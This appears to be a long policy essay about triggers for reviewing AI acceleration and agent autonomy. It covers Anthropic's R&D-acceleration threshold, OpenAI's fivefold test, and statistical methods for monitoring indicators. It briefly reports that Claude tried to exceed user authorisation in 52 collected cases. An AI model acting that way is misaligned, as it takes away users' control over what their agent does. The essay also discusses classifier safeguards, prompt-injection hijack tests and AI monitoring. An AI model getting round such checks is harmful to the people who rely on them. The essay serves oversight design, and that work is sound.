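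The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had put it at about 1.7 in a recent system card, the document released with a model. The acceleration is clearest in newer internal models, which outsiders cannot test, and adding them raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz says that someone using only public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

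Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to messier real work. Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities, which ought to include both kinds of work.

METR's baseline period already includes some use of AI, since Anthropic staff were using coding agents by August 2025. If AI had raised the average rate over that period by 10%, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would correspond to about 2.1 against a baseline with no AI help. Retellings have also simplified the baseline, which covers 19 months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compared the pace with "a year ago", and Cotra compared it with the previous twelve months.

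Because the estimate is 1.9 and its interval is so wide, whether the threshold is met depends on the standard of proof. The policy requires Anthropic to "determine" that the conditions hold but doesn't specify a standard. If future estimates have the same proportional error as METR's AECI figure, a company that waits until the whole confidence interval is above 2 would act at an estimate of about 2.5, one that uses the central estimate would act at 2, and one that acts as soon as the interval reaches 2 would do so at about 1.4. A developer can switch between these standards without changing its policy.

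For an event as serious as runaway AI progress, waiting for an estimate of 2.5 seems hard to defend. A usage trigger can reasonably be cautious too. The rule should specify which figure it uses, and if a reading's interval includes the threshold, a public statement should be made that the result is unclear.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

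The policy's test for cause is only whether it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A guess of 80% easily meets that test, and a much lower one would too.

However, the 80% figure complicates the other condition. Suppose the past rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributes 0.72, and progress without AI would run at 1.18. The actual rate is then only 1.6 times what it would be without AI. If "the rate we'd expect" in the policy means the rate without significant AI help, Anthropic would be well short of double. On these assumptions, the actual rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the past rate to be at least double both baselines.

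Cotra's summary bases the threshold only on the past record, using the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. On that reading, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Both readings of the sentence are reasonable, and the gap between 2 and 2.7 is larger than most of the disagreements about measurement. A worked example in the policy, like the one it gives for 9-fold and 81-fold, would have made clear which reading was intended.

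Triggers for autonomy indicators are better without a test of cause, because finding out why an indicator moved is the purpose of the review. If a developer had to show that users' habits had changed before it looked into a rising auto-approve share, it would have to do the review before opening it. Anthropic's threshold needs such a test because it is meant to detect one specific process, but the company could still let a doubling from any cause start an inquiry, then use the finding on cause to decide what safeguards follow.

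### Crossing a line on expectation

Cotra reports that in the first week of November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. In an amended S-1 on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and said it was not relying on observations of current models.

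The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic "observes or expects", so Anthropic can act before a measurement confirms it. Including expectations makes sense because measurements arrive late. METR's review of the July 15 models came out 113 days after that date. At double the baseline rate, 113 days bring about seven and a half months of normal progress, so a developer that waits for a confirmed measurement will be preparing for models it has already surpassed.

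Anthropic's wording is weak because "expect" has no date or probability attached. It could mean that a doubling is more likely than not within three months, or fairly likely within two years. An outsider cannot check either reading, or later say that the forecast was wrong. A company that preferred not to cross the threshold could keep judging for a long time that its expectation fell just short.

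In this case, the company declared the threshold met. That gives the statement some credibility, as does the legal liability a company can face for misleading investors in an S-1. But such filings tend to list risks broadly, and a company about to sell shares can benefit from a reputation for rapid progress. The statement is good evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but it adds little to METR's measurements as evidence of how fast the company's models were improving.

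A forecast trigger for usage can be much more exact. For example, a developer could require a review when it forecasts at least an even chance that unattended sessions will exceed its reviewers' capacity within six months. It would record a forecast each quarter and later publish how the forecasts compared with what happened. If they were consistently too low, outsiders would have reason to ask for a lower probability threshold or a longer horizon.

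### What the determination required of Anthropic

The clearest consequence of crossing the threshold is that some Risk Reports require external review. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version is significantly redacted, at least one external reviewer must examine the report. A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models.

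The reviewer receives the report, with only legally necessary redactions, within a week of its submission to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. The trust must approve the reviewer, and neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the next one after the August edition is due by mid-February 2027.

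The trigger is based on a company's rate of progress, but the external review requirement applies to "highly capable" models. If Anthropic met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, it could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that the requirement does not yet apply. The policy says the threshold is intended to reflect its definition of highly capable models, but it does not say which model qualifies when Anthropic meets the threshold because of expected progress. A usage trigger needs to specify what the review covers, whether one product, one model or everything that contributes to the indicator.

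The determination is also relevant to two commitments about competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and delay development as needed until it can. If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must match their overall level of risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Outside these two scenarios, the company says it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety but does not promise to do so.

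The policy's table lists further plans for this threshold. The one closest to autonomy monitoring is an "eyes on everything" system, in which Anthropic would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by the AI systems. Other plans include ambitious security research, regular assessments of Claude's behaviour and stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter and include protection even against top-tier states and malicious insiders, but the company says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

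The result is closer to a review trigger than to a restriction on development. The long dispute over 1.97 and 2 therefore looks somewhat disproportionate, since a developer could have accepted the external review at 1.8 with only a modest burden. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. For instance, an alert at 1.5 times the baseline rate would have given outsiders a formal reason to examine the evidence before the company had to give a yes-or-no answer.

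### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also compares the speed of progress with a past period. It has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The High level measures help to researchers, the meaning that Anthropic ruled out in its own policy.

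A model can reach the upper level, "Critical", in either of two ways. It can be an AI agent that works as a superhuman research scientist, or it can bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with this pace continuing for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time, which implies about 20 weeks for the original step.

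| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025, Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Pace required | 2 times the baseline | 5 times the baseline |
| Baseline | Expected rate and fastest extended past rate, without significant AI help | Progress in 2024 |
| Unit of progress | Aggregate capabilities | One model generation |
| How long the new pace must last | Not stated | Several months |
| Can an expected speed-up count? | Yes | Not under the speed test |
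| Main consequence | External review of significantly redacted Risk Reports; delay in two scenarios | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The gap between doubling the pace of progress and quintupling it is larger than it looks because the gains compound. In Anthropic's example, the normal pace is a 9-fold scale-up in a year, so double the pace is 81-fold and five times the pace is 59,049-fold. If OpenAI were progressing at the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, a generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take 10, which is still far from meeting OpenAI's fivefold speed test.

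OpenAI calls the speed test a lagging indicator. If a generation takes four weeks and the developer waits three months to see whether the pace lasts, three generations will have arrived before the test is met. The superhuman research scientist test is supposed to give earlier warning, and the speed test is mainly a backstop in case the developer misjudges the other test.

OpenAI's baseline is easy to identify because it is a named year, and the company cannot move it forward unnoticed. Its unit of progress, the model generation, is less reliable because developers decide what to call a generation and how often to release one. A company that released smaller updates more often might seem to have sped up, and a critic could not easily show that the steps were smaller than the one from o1 to o3. An index like AECI avoids this problem, but it depends on benchmarks that models may eventually master.

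OpenAI's threshold is higher partly because the consequence of crossing it is harsher. A company would not want to halt all development because of a measurement error, so it has a reason to require a large and lasting change. Applying OpenAI's threshold of "five times, for several months" to turn duration or unattended sessions would delay an inquiry as long as a halt, even though an inquiry is a much milder response.

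### Who can check the reading

METR could challenge Anthropic's August judgment only because it saw the private report. The public version did not contain enough information to calculate the 1.97 figure. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February argument also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey.

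The November assessment reduced this problem but did not solve it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free tokens for the work. Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Lorica notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors move faster.

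METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it shows. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have read it differently. Anthropic's September proposal to embed evaluators from multiple organizations would help more with this problem than giving METR alone further access.

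Usage figures should be easier to share with evaluators than training details, because figures such as the 99th percentile of turn duration could not help a competitor build a model. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish similar numbers. The main obstacle is customers' privacy, since session logs contain their code, documents and messages. An evaluator could avoid most of this problem by working with counts for each group of users and each product version, together with the exact definition of each count. It would also need to check a sample of the underlying logs on the developer's own systems, because a count of unattended sessions is only as accurate as the classifier that identifies them.

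## Comparison with earlier product versions

Counts for each product version would also let an evaluator check a version trigger, which fires when a new version differs from an earlier one by more than a stated margin. Each release has a date and an approver, so a developer that compares versions can learn of a change while there is still time to alter the product. The method of comparison determines how much of the change the developer can attribute to the release.

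### Designs for comparing two versions

The developer can run the old and new versions on the same test tasks. Suppose the old version stops to ask a question in 30 of 200 tasks and the new one in 12. The tasks are identical and no customers take part, so the difference comes from the product or from chance. The developer can expect longer turns after the release, but it does not yet know whether customers will supervise the new version differently.

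An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and comparing agents on identical tasks may not separate the effects of the two. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, used Claude Code version 2.1.206 for its original runs. Claude Opus 5 came out later and required version 2.1.219 or above, so the researchers tested it on 2.1.220 and kept the other models on 2.1.206. If Opus 5 behaves differently from Opus 4.8 in those results, the cause could be the model or the newer software. A version trigger can fire without identifying the cause, because customers receive both changes together, but a reviewer looking for the cause would need to distinguish them.

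A developer can measure how a new version changes customers' behaviour by assigning it at random during a staged release. For example, it can give the new version to a random 10% of users and compare them with a random group on the old one. Holidays, advertising and an influx of beginners affect both groups alike, so a difference in their auto-approve shares shows the effect of the release, including how people reacted to it. However, a two-week test misses the effect of trust that takes six months to build.

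A before-and-after comparison needs only the usage series, but it provides the weakest evidence that a release caused a change. In early 2026, for example, the doubling of Claude Code's user base or the end of the holidays could have changed turn duration even without a release.

| Design | What it holds constant | What a difference can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks on both versions | Tasks and test conditions | The product behaves differently | How customers respond |
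| Random assignment of users | Types of user, season, outside events | The release changed how people use the product | Effects that take months |
| Before and after | Nothing, unless the analyst adjusts for it | Use changed around the time of the release | Other causes |

### A margin from clinical trials

Two versions will rarely produce identical measurements, so the developer has to decide how large a difference matters. An ordinary significance test is a poor way to decide this, because a company with little data will usually find no significant difference even if the product has changed a lot.

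Drug regulators face the same problem when a company compares a new drug with an established one. In a *non-inferiority* trial, the company must show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Under the US FDA's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the new drug passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its shortfall lies below the margin. That guidance covers only effectiveness, but the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also covers "non-inferior safety", meaning no unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect.

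The FDA's account of reteplase, a heart attack drug, gives an example of how to set a margin. Earlier trials showed that the established treatment, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The FDA decided that a new drug should not lose more than half of the cautious figure. Trial data for reteplase therefore had to rule out a rise in mortality of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase, and they did.

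A developer can reason in the same way from its oversight capacity. Suppose its reviewers can keep up as long as the auto-approve share stays below 30%, and the share for the current version is 24%. The company has six points to spare. If it decides that one release may use up at most half of them, its margin is three points. The 95% interval for the increase, with *n* sessions on each version, is approximately:

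new share − old share ± 1.96 × √[(old × (1 − old) + new × (1 − new)) ÷ n]

The table applies this to four invented releases.

| Sessions per version | Old and new share | Increase in points (95% interval) | Result with a three-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24%, 25% | 1 (−2.8 to 4.8) | Review, because the data cannot rule out three points |
| 5,000 | 24%, 25% | 1 (−0.7 to 2.7) | Pass |
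| 50,000 | 24%, 26% | 2 (1.5 to 2.5) | Pass, although the share has clearly risen |
| 50,000 | 24%, 28% | 4 (3.5 to 4.5) | Review |

The developer has to hold a review if the one-point increase appears in 1,000 sessions, but not if it appears in 5,000. The non-inferiority rule therefore rewards a developer for collecting more data, whereas a significance test would have found no significant change in either case. Real intervals would be wider than these because the formula treats sessions as independent, but one person's sessions tend to resemble each other.

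The release that went from 24% to 26% passes even though the share clearly rose. The FDA guidance describes the same outcome for a drug that is measurably worse than its comparator but within the margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music company Spotify checks certain measures in its randomised product tests against a non-inferiority margin and also runs a separate test for any deterioration. An AI developer could record a detectable rise in its release notes and keep the full review for rises that might exceed the margin.

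Careless measurement makes a pass more likely, as the FDA warns, because most errors shrink the difference between the groups. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Users of an AI product can often choose their own model. If 10% of each group used the other group's version, a true increase of 3.5 points would be measured as 2.8 points. Along with the result, a developer should publish how many people switched.

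The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages changing a margin after the fact, because a company would struggle to prove that the data did not influence the change. The agency also rejects a wider margin based on benefits that a company only expects elsewhere. The FDA allows a wider margin if the drug has shown an important advantage. Neither approach would let a developer double its margin on the promise that the new version will make users more productive.

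A developer could also use two margins. Starting in 2008, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in major cardiovascular events before approval. If the data could not rule out a 30% increase as well, the company generally had to run another trial after approval. The FDA has since proposed dropping this uniform requirement, but the sequence suits software because data accumulate quickly. A release could pass a wide margin after two weeks and a narrower one after three months.

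### How small increases add up

The main weakness of a version trigger is that it can miss increases that build up over several releases. Suppose the trigger allows each release to raise an indicator by up to 10% over the previous version. If nine releases in a row each add 8%, and the developer has enough data each time to rule out a 10% increase, all nine pass even though the indicator has doubled (1.08⁹ ≈ 2.00).

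Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*, which Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) define in *A victim of its own progress* as the gradual erosion of demonstrated efficacy over successive non-inferiority trials. Medical devices may be the nearest parallel to software. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, raises the concern about coronary stents and heart valves when makers test each new generation only against the one before.

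Large developers are more exposed to this than small ones. A company can pass with an estimated increase of 8% only if its interval extends less than two points above the estimate. If a smaller company's intervals extend five points above, it can pass only with estimated increases below 5%, and doubling would take 15 releases instead of nine.

The remedy is to compare each release with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one. If the developer also sets a limit of 25% above the fixed version, the third release in the example triggers a review, because three increases of 8% compound to about 26%. Lev and colleagues recommend a similar approach for drugs, basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug.

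Old software is harder to keep available than old drugs. Few customers would accept a two-year-old version, so the developer may have to multiply the results of past comparisons between successive versions. If each result is accurate to within 2% and the errors are independent, the product of nine is accurate to within about 6%. The product is less accurate if the errors are all in the same direction. For example, if users who switch versions make every 8% increase look like 6.4%, the total increase after nine releases appears to be 75% instead of 100%. The developer can check the total by keeping the old version in-house and running it on a fixed set of test tasks.

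Comparing versions also requires a definition of what counts as a version. Claude Code was at version 2.1.205 in mid-July 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes behaviour that began with 2.1.283. If each of those 78 steps had raised a measure of autonomy by 1%, the measure would have more than doubled, yet hardly any test could have detected a single step. Comparing the versions in use at the start of each quarter makes more sense for a product that changes this often. Any release that changes the model, the interface or the default permissions would also get its own comparison.

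### Growth between releases

Claude Code's longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that a comparison made at release can also miss growth entirely. Even randomly assigning people to the old and new versions cannot reveal a habit that spreads equally in both groups.

Suppose three releases came out while the longest turns grew from 25 to 45 minutes, and randomised tests found that each release lengthened them by 3%. Together, the releases would explain growth by a factor of 1.09. The actual factor was 1.8, so the remaining factor of 1.65 would have come from changes that affected both the old and new versions or happened between tests.

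Comparing today's reading with the fixed version's original reading would capture all of this growth, but also any changes in the mix of users unless the developer standardised for them. Publishing both figures, 1.09 from the randomised tests and 1.8 from the usage series, shows how much growth the developer's releases do not explain. The developer still needs a level or rate trigger that operates between releases.

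### When Claude Code changed its default

In August 2026, a new default in Claude Code changed both the value and the meaning of an autonomy indicator. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions in place of the user, as a research preview on March 24. Anthropic opened it to all users on July 10 and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from August 14. Users who had set a different default kept it. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, auto mode became the default on every plan with version 2.1.283. A usage series therefore has several breaks, on different dates for different customers.

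Manual approval had already weakened before the switch. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in a "bypass" mode that skips permission checks. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own permission rule, including 5% whose rule allowed any command and another 43% whose rule had almost the same effect. Users approved 97% of the prompts that did appear.

An approval rate of 97% does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some of what Claude asks. Independent data also suggest that scrutiny declines over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell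 from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of the shift. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings indicate.

The table shows how the switch could affect an auto-approve share. Only the 25% for sessions with no check before the switch comes from Anthropic, and the other inputs are invented.

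| Share of sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves actions | 70% | 20% |
| The classifier checks actions | 5% | 70% |
| No check | 25% | 10% |
| **Auto-approve share: no person approves each action** | **30%** | **80%** |
| **Unchecked share: neither a person nor the classifier** | **25%** | **10%** |

The August change to the default setting more than doubles one measure and cuts the other by more than half. Before the change, the auto-approve share measured how many people had chosen to turn off the default protection, so it was a rough indicator of trust. It now mostly measures how many people left the settings alone.

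A session's label also doesn't show which of its actions were checked. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier does not examine file searches or edits inside the project folder, so some actions in an auto-mode session go unchecked. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest permission rules, so someone who had allowed all Python commands in manual mode may have more actions checked after switching. Other product changes can distort a trend based on permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that running commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated area of the computer, reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

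### Is the new mode safer?

Anthropic's best evidence is its experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Both stopped 137, and neither stopped 110. Adding human review of every command to auto mode would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

With a gap this large, auto mode would pass any reasonable non-inferiority margin. The result may not apply to ordinary work, because Anthropic ran the study on its own product and in a test environment. The testers, hired through a research vendor, knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. If their own code were at stake, they would still have to be several times as careful as they were in the study to match the classifier.

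Data from real use point the same way but are weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have differed from the rest. Anthropic also does not report what share of all sessions its systems flagged. If they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, manual approval would have slightly fewer harmful sessions per million (63 versus 72).

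Two outside organisations also tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs repeatedly tried to hijack Anthropic's latest models through material the agent reads, and none of the attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so there was almost no room for auto mode to do better.

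An earlier internal test was less favourable. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go further than the user had authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

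In an August 2026 blog post, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. Willison also pointed out that it misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation. That seems fair, because there is strong evidence that auto mode is better than people approving actions out of habit, but little evidence about how it compares with careful review.

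### Should a safety improvement trigger a review?

A developer could object that a review makes no sense when a change reduces risk. If the auto-approve share rose because the company replaced a weak safeguard with a better one, the extra paperwork might discourage the next improvement.

A review should check the claim that risk has fallen. If improvements were exempt, the developer could avoid a review by describing a change as an improvement. A change that lowers the average risk can also raise it for some people. Here, users of bypass mode gain a check, but careful reviewers who accept the new default lose one.

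One faulty update to the classifier could also weaken protection for every user at once, whereas people who approve prompts make their mistakes separately. If auto mode leads people to run agents for longer, total harm can grow even though each session is safer. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. An increase of that size alone would not cancel out a fall in the share of harmful sessions from 6.3% to 2.4%. To do that, the number of sessions would have to rise to about 2.6 times its earlier level.

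A review should therefore happen only once, preferably before the launch. By then Anthropic had already gathered most of the evidence a review would need. The reviewers would have had to add results for careful users, the rate at which safety systems flag sessions in each mode, and a plan for monitoring the classifier. They could then set a new baseline.

### Measuring the old and new definitions in parallel

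To keep the series usable, the developer can calculate the old and new indicators from the same logs for several months before and after the change. The preview of auto mode began 143 days before auto mode became the default, which would have left enough time to build a history for a new measure. If the logs are detailed enough, the developer can also recalculate earlier months under the new definition. The FDA permits a similar step when a new trial uses a different outcome from the old ones, if the historical records are good enough.

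Parallel definitions do not show what users would have done if the default had stayed the same. To estimate that, the developer can leave a random group of users on the old default for a few months. The group should be small and its members free to switch, because the old default may be less safe. The readings below are invented.

| Indicator | June | July | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
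| Old definition, all users: sessions in which no person approves each action | 28% | 30% | 80% | 82% |
| Old definition, group left on the old default | 28% | 30% | 33% | 35% |
| New definition, all users: actions that neither a person nor the classifier checks | 40% | 42% | 18% | 19% |

Between July and September, the old indicator rises by 50 points. It rises by three in the group that kept the old default, so about 47 points come from the switch and three from the existing gradual trend. Because the new indicator has data from before August, reviewers can see that it fell from 42% to 18% and have a baseline for any later rise.

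If Anthropic did not keep such a group, analysts could use the staggered rollout as a rougher substitute, comparing the plans that switched on August 14 with Enterprise customers, who at first kept the old default. But companies often set their own rules for these tools, so the two sets of users may have been changing at different rates anyway.

A conversion factor can join the old and new series only while both measures move together, as they might after a minor change in how the developer counts sessions. In July the new measure is 1.4 times the old one. Dividing the new measure's October value of 19% by 1.4 gives 14%, but the old measure's October value is 82%. After a change like auto mode, the developer should publish two separate series and mark the break.

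The share of dangerous actions that the safeguard stops would keep its meaning across product versions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing human reviewers with planted errors and blocking each planted action before it can take effect. A developer could give the same test to people and to the classifier every quarter. Anthropic's results of 13.6% for people and 89% for auto mode would be natural starting values.

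## False alarms and missed changes

A test with planted commands gives slightly different results each quarter, even if the safeguard stays the same. Suppose a developer plants 100 dangerous commands every quarter, and its classifier stops 89% of such commands in the long run. It might stop 93 in one quarter and 84 in the next. A trigger that requires a review when the classifier stops fewer than 85 would fire by chance in about 8% of quarters.

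Moving the line to 80 would cut these false alarms to about 0.3% of quarters, but the trigger would miss more real changes. If the classifier's true rate fell to 80%, the trigger would fire in 87% of quarters with the line at 85, but in only 44% with the line at 80. A larger test would reduce both kinds of error, but with a test of fixed size, moving the line reduces one only by increasing the other.

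### Weighing the two errors

The right balance depends on what a review costs and what a missed change could cost:

expected cost per reading = (chance of no change × chance of a false alarm × cost of a needless review) + (chance of a change × chance of missing it × cost of missing it)

The table shows this calculation for the two lines. It uses two invented numbers, a 5% chance that the true rate has fallen to 80% and a cost of $40,000 for a needless review.

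| | Review below 85 | Review below 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | 8% | 0.3% |
| Chance of missing a fall to 80% | 13% | 56% |
| Expected cost per quarter if a missed change costs $40,000 | $3,300 | $1,200 |
| Expected cost per quarter if a missed change costs $1 million | $9,500 | $28,100 |

The line at 85 is cheaper once a missed change costs more than about $137,000, or three to four times the cost of a review. *Simulation Based Evaluation of Time Series for Syndromic Surveillance of Cattle*, a Swiss study of early warning for animal disease, chose its alarm threshold by assuming that false and missed alarms cost the same. For an agent with access to customers' systems, that assumption would probably make the trigger not sensitive enough, because a review takes a few weeks of staff time, while an unnoticed fault could affect thousands of people.

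The Swiss study also calculates the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real. In the example, it is 36% for the line at 85, so almost two thirds of reviews would find nothing even when that line is the cheaper choice. Fruitless reviews therefore don't prove that a trigger is badly set. But besides costing money in salaries, they may lead staff to start ignoring the alarms.

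### Three control charts

Factories have long used control charts to separate real changes from ordinary variation. A chart needs a baseline average and a *standard deviation*, which measures how widely readings vary around that average. If readings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 95% fall within two standard deviations of the average and 99.7% within three.

Suppose a product's auto-approve share averages 30% in normal weeks, with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

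The *Shewhart chart* tests each reading separately. It raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means above 36% or below 24%.

The *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, gives the most weight to recent readings but never entirely drops the old ones:

new EWMA = λ × new reading + (1 − λ) × previous EWMA

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) starts at the baseline average. With λ = 0.2, each new reading gets a fifth of the weight. The chart triggers an alarm when the EWMA is further from the baseline than L × standard deviation × √(λ ÷ (2 − λ)). With L = 2.938, a setting from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, that distance is 1.96 points, so the upper limit is about 32%. The exact limits are slightly tighter for the first few readings.

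*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations from the baseline. For increases, the formula is:

new CUSUM = the larger of 0 and (previous CUSUM + deviation − k)

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up deviations from the baseline, measured in standard deviations. One sum tracks increases and another tracks decreases. An allowance, k, is subtracted from each deviation so that small random ones don't accumulate. The chart signals a change when either sum passes a limit, h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

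The table applies all three to 13 invented weeks with a one-week jump in week 3 and a slow rise from week 8.

| Week | Share (Shewhart limit 36%) | EWMA (limit 32.0%) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 31% | 30.0% | 0 |
| 3 | **37%, fires** | 31.4% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 29% | 30.9% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 28% | 30.4% | 0.5 |
| 6 | 29% | 30.1% | 0 |
| 7 | 31% | 30.3% | 0 |
| 8 | 32% | 30.6% | 0.5 |
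| 9 | 32% | 30.9% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 33% | 31.3% | 2.0 |
| 11 | 33% | 31.7% | 3.0 |
| 12 | 34% | **32.1%, fires** | 4.5 |
| 13 | 34% | 32.5% | **6.0, fires** |

Only the Shewhart chart detects the jump in week 3. The EWMA and CUSUM charts would have signaled a week later if the share had stayed at 37%. The EWMA chart detects the slow rise in week 12, and the CUSUM chart detects it in week 13. If the share kept rising by a point every two weeks, the Shewhart chart would not signal again until week 18.

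CUSUM also helps reviewers estimate when the level changed and what it changed to. The sum had been above zero for six weeks when the alarm fired, which dates the change to about week 8. The textbook's formula for the new level is baseline + k × standard deviation + (standard deviation × CUSUM ÷ number of weeks above zero). Here, that gives 30 + 1 + (2 × 6 ÷ 6), or 33%, which matches the average of weeks 8 to 13.

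### Average run length

To compare charts fairly, statisticians use the *average run length*, the average number of readings before a chart fires. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. These are the textbook's figures for charts that watch for changes in both directions:

| Size of the change | Shewhart | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
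| No change | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

With weekly readings, the Shewhart chart would take ten months on average to detect a rise in the auto-approve share from 30% to 32%. CUSUM would take about ten weeks and raise fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects large jumps slightly faster, so practitioners often run both.

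The allowance k should be half the size of the change that the developer most wants to detect. With this k, the chart detects that change with the shortest delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate, according to the university slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026). The developer therefore has to decide how large a change matters, and could reuse the margin from its version trigger.

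Adding rules to a Shewhart chart, such as an alarm after seven readings in a row above the average, greatly increases false alarms, according to the textbook. A better option it describes is to give CUSUM a head start after a correction, by restarting it at half its limit in case the correction did not work. This shortens the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms only falls from 465 readings to 430. A developer that has just closed a gap in its monitoring would have good reason to use the head start.

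### Why usage data need a forecast

These run lengths assume that a stable indicator's readings vary independently around a constant average. The standard calculations for EWMA charts make the same assumption, according to the documentation for the statistics software SAS. Usage data violate this assumption in at least three ways.

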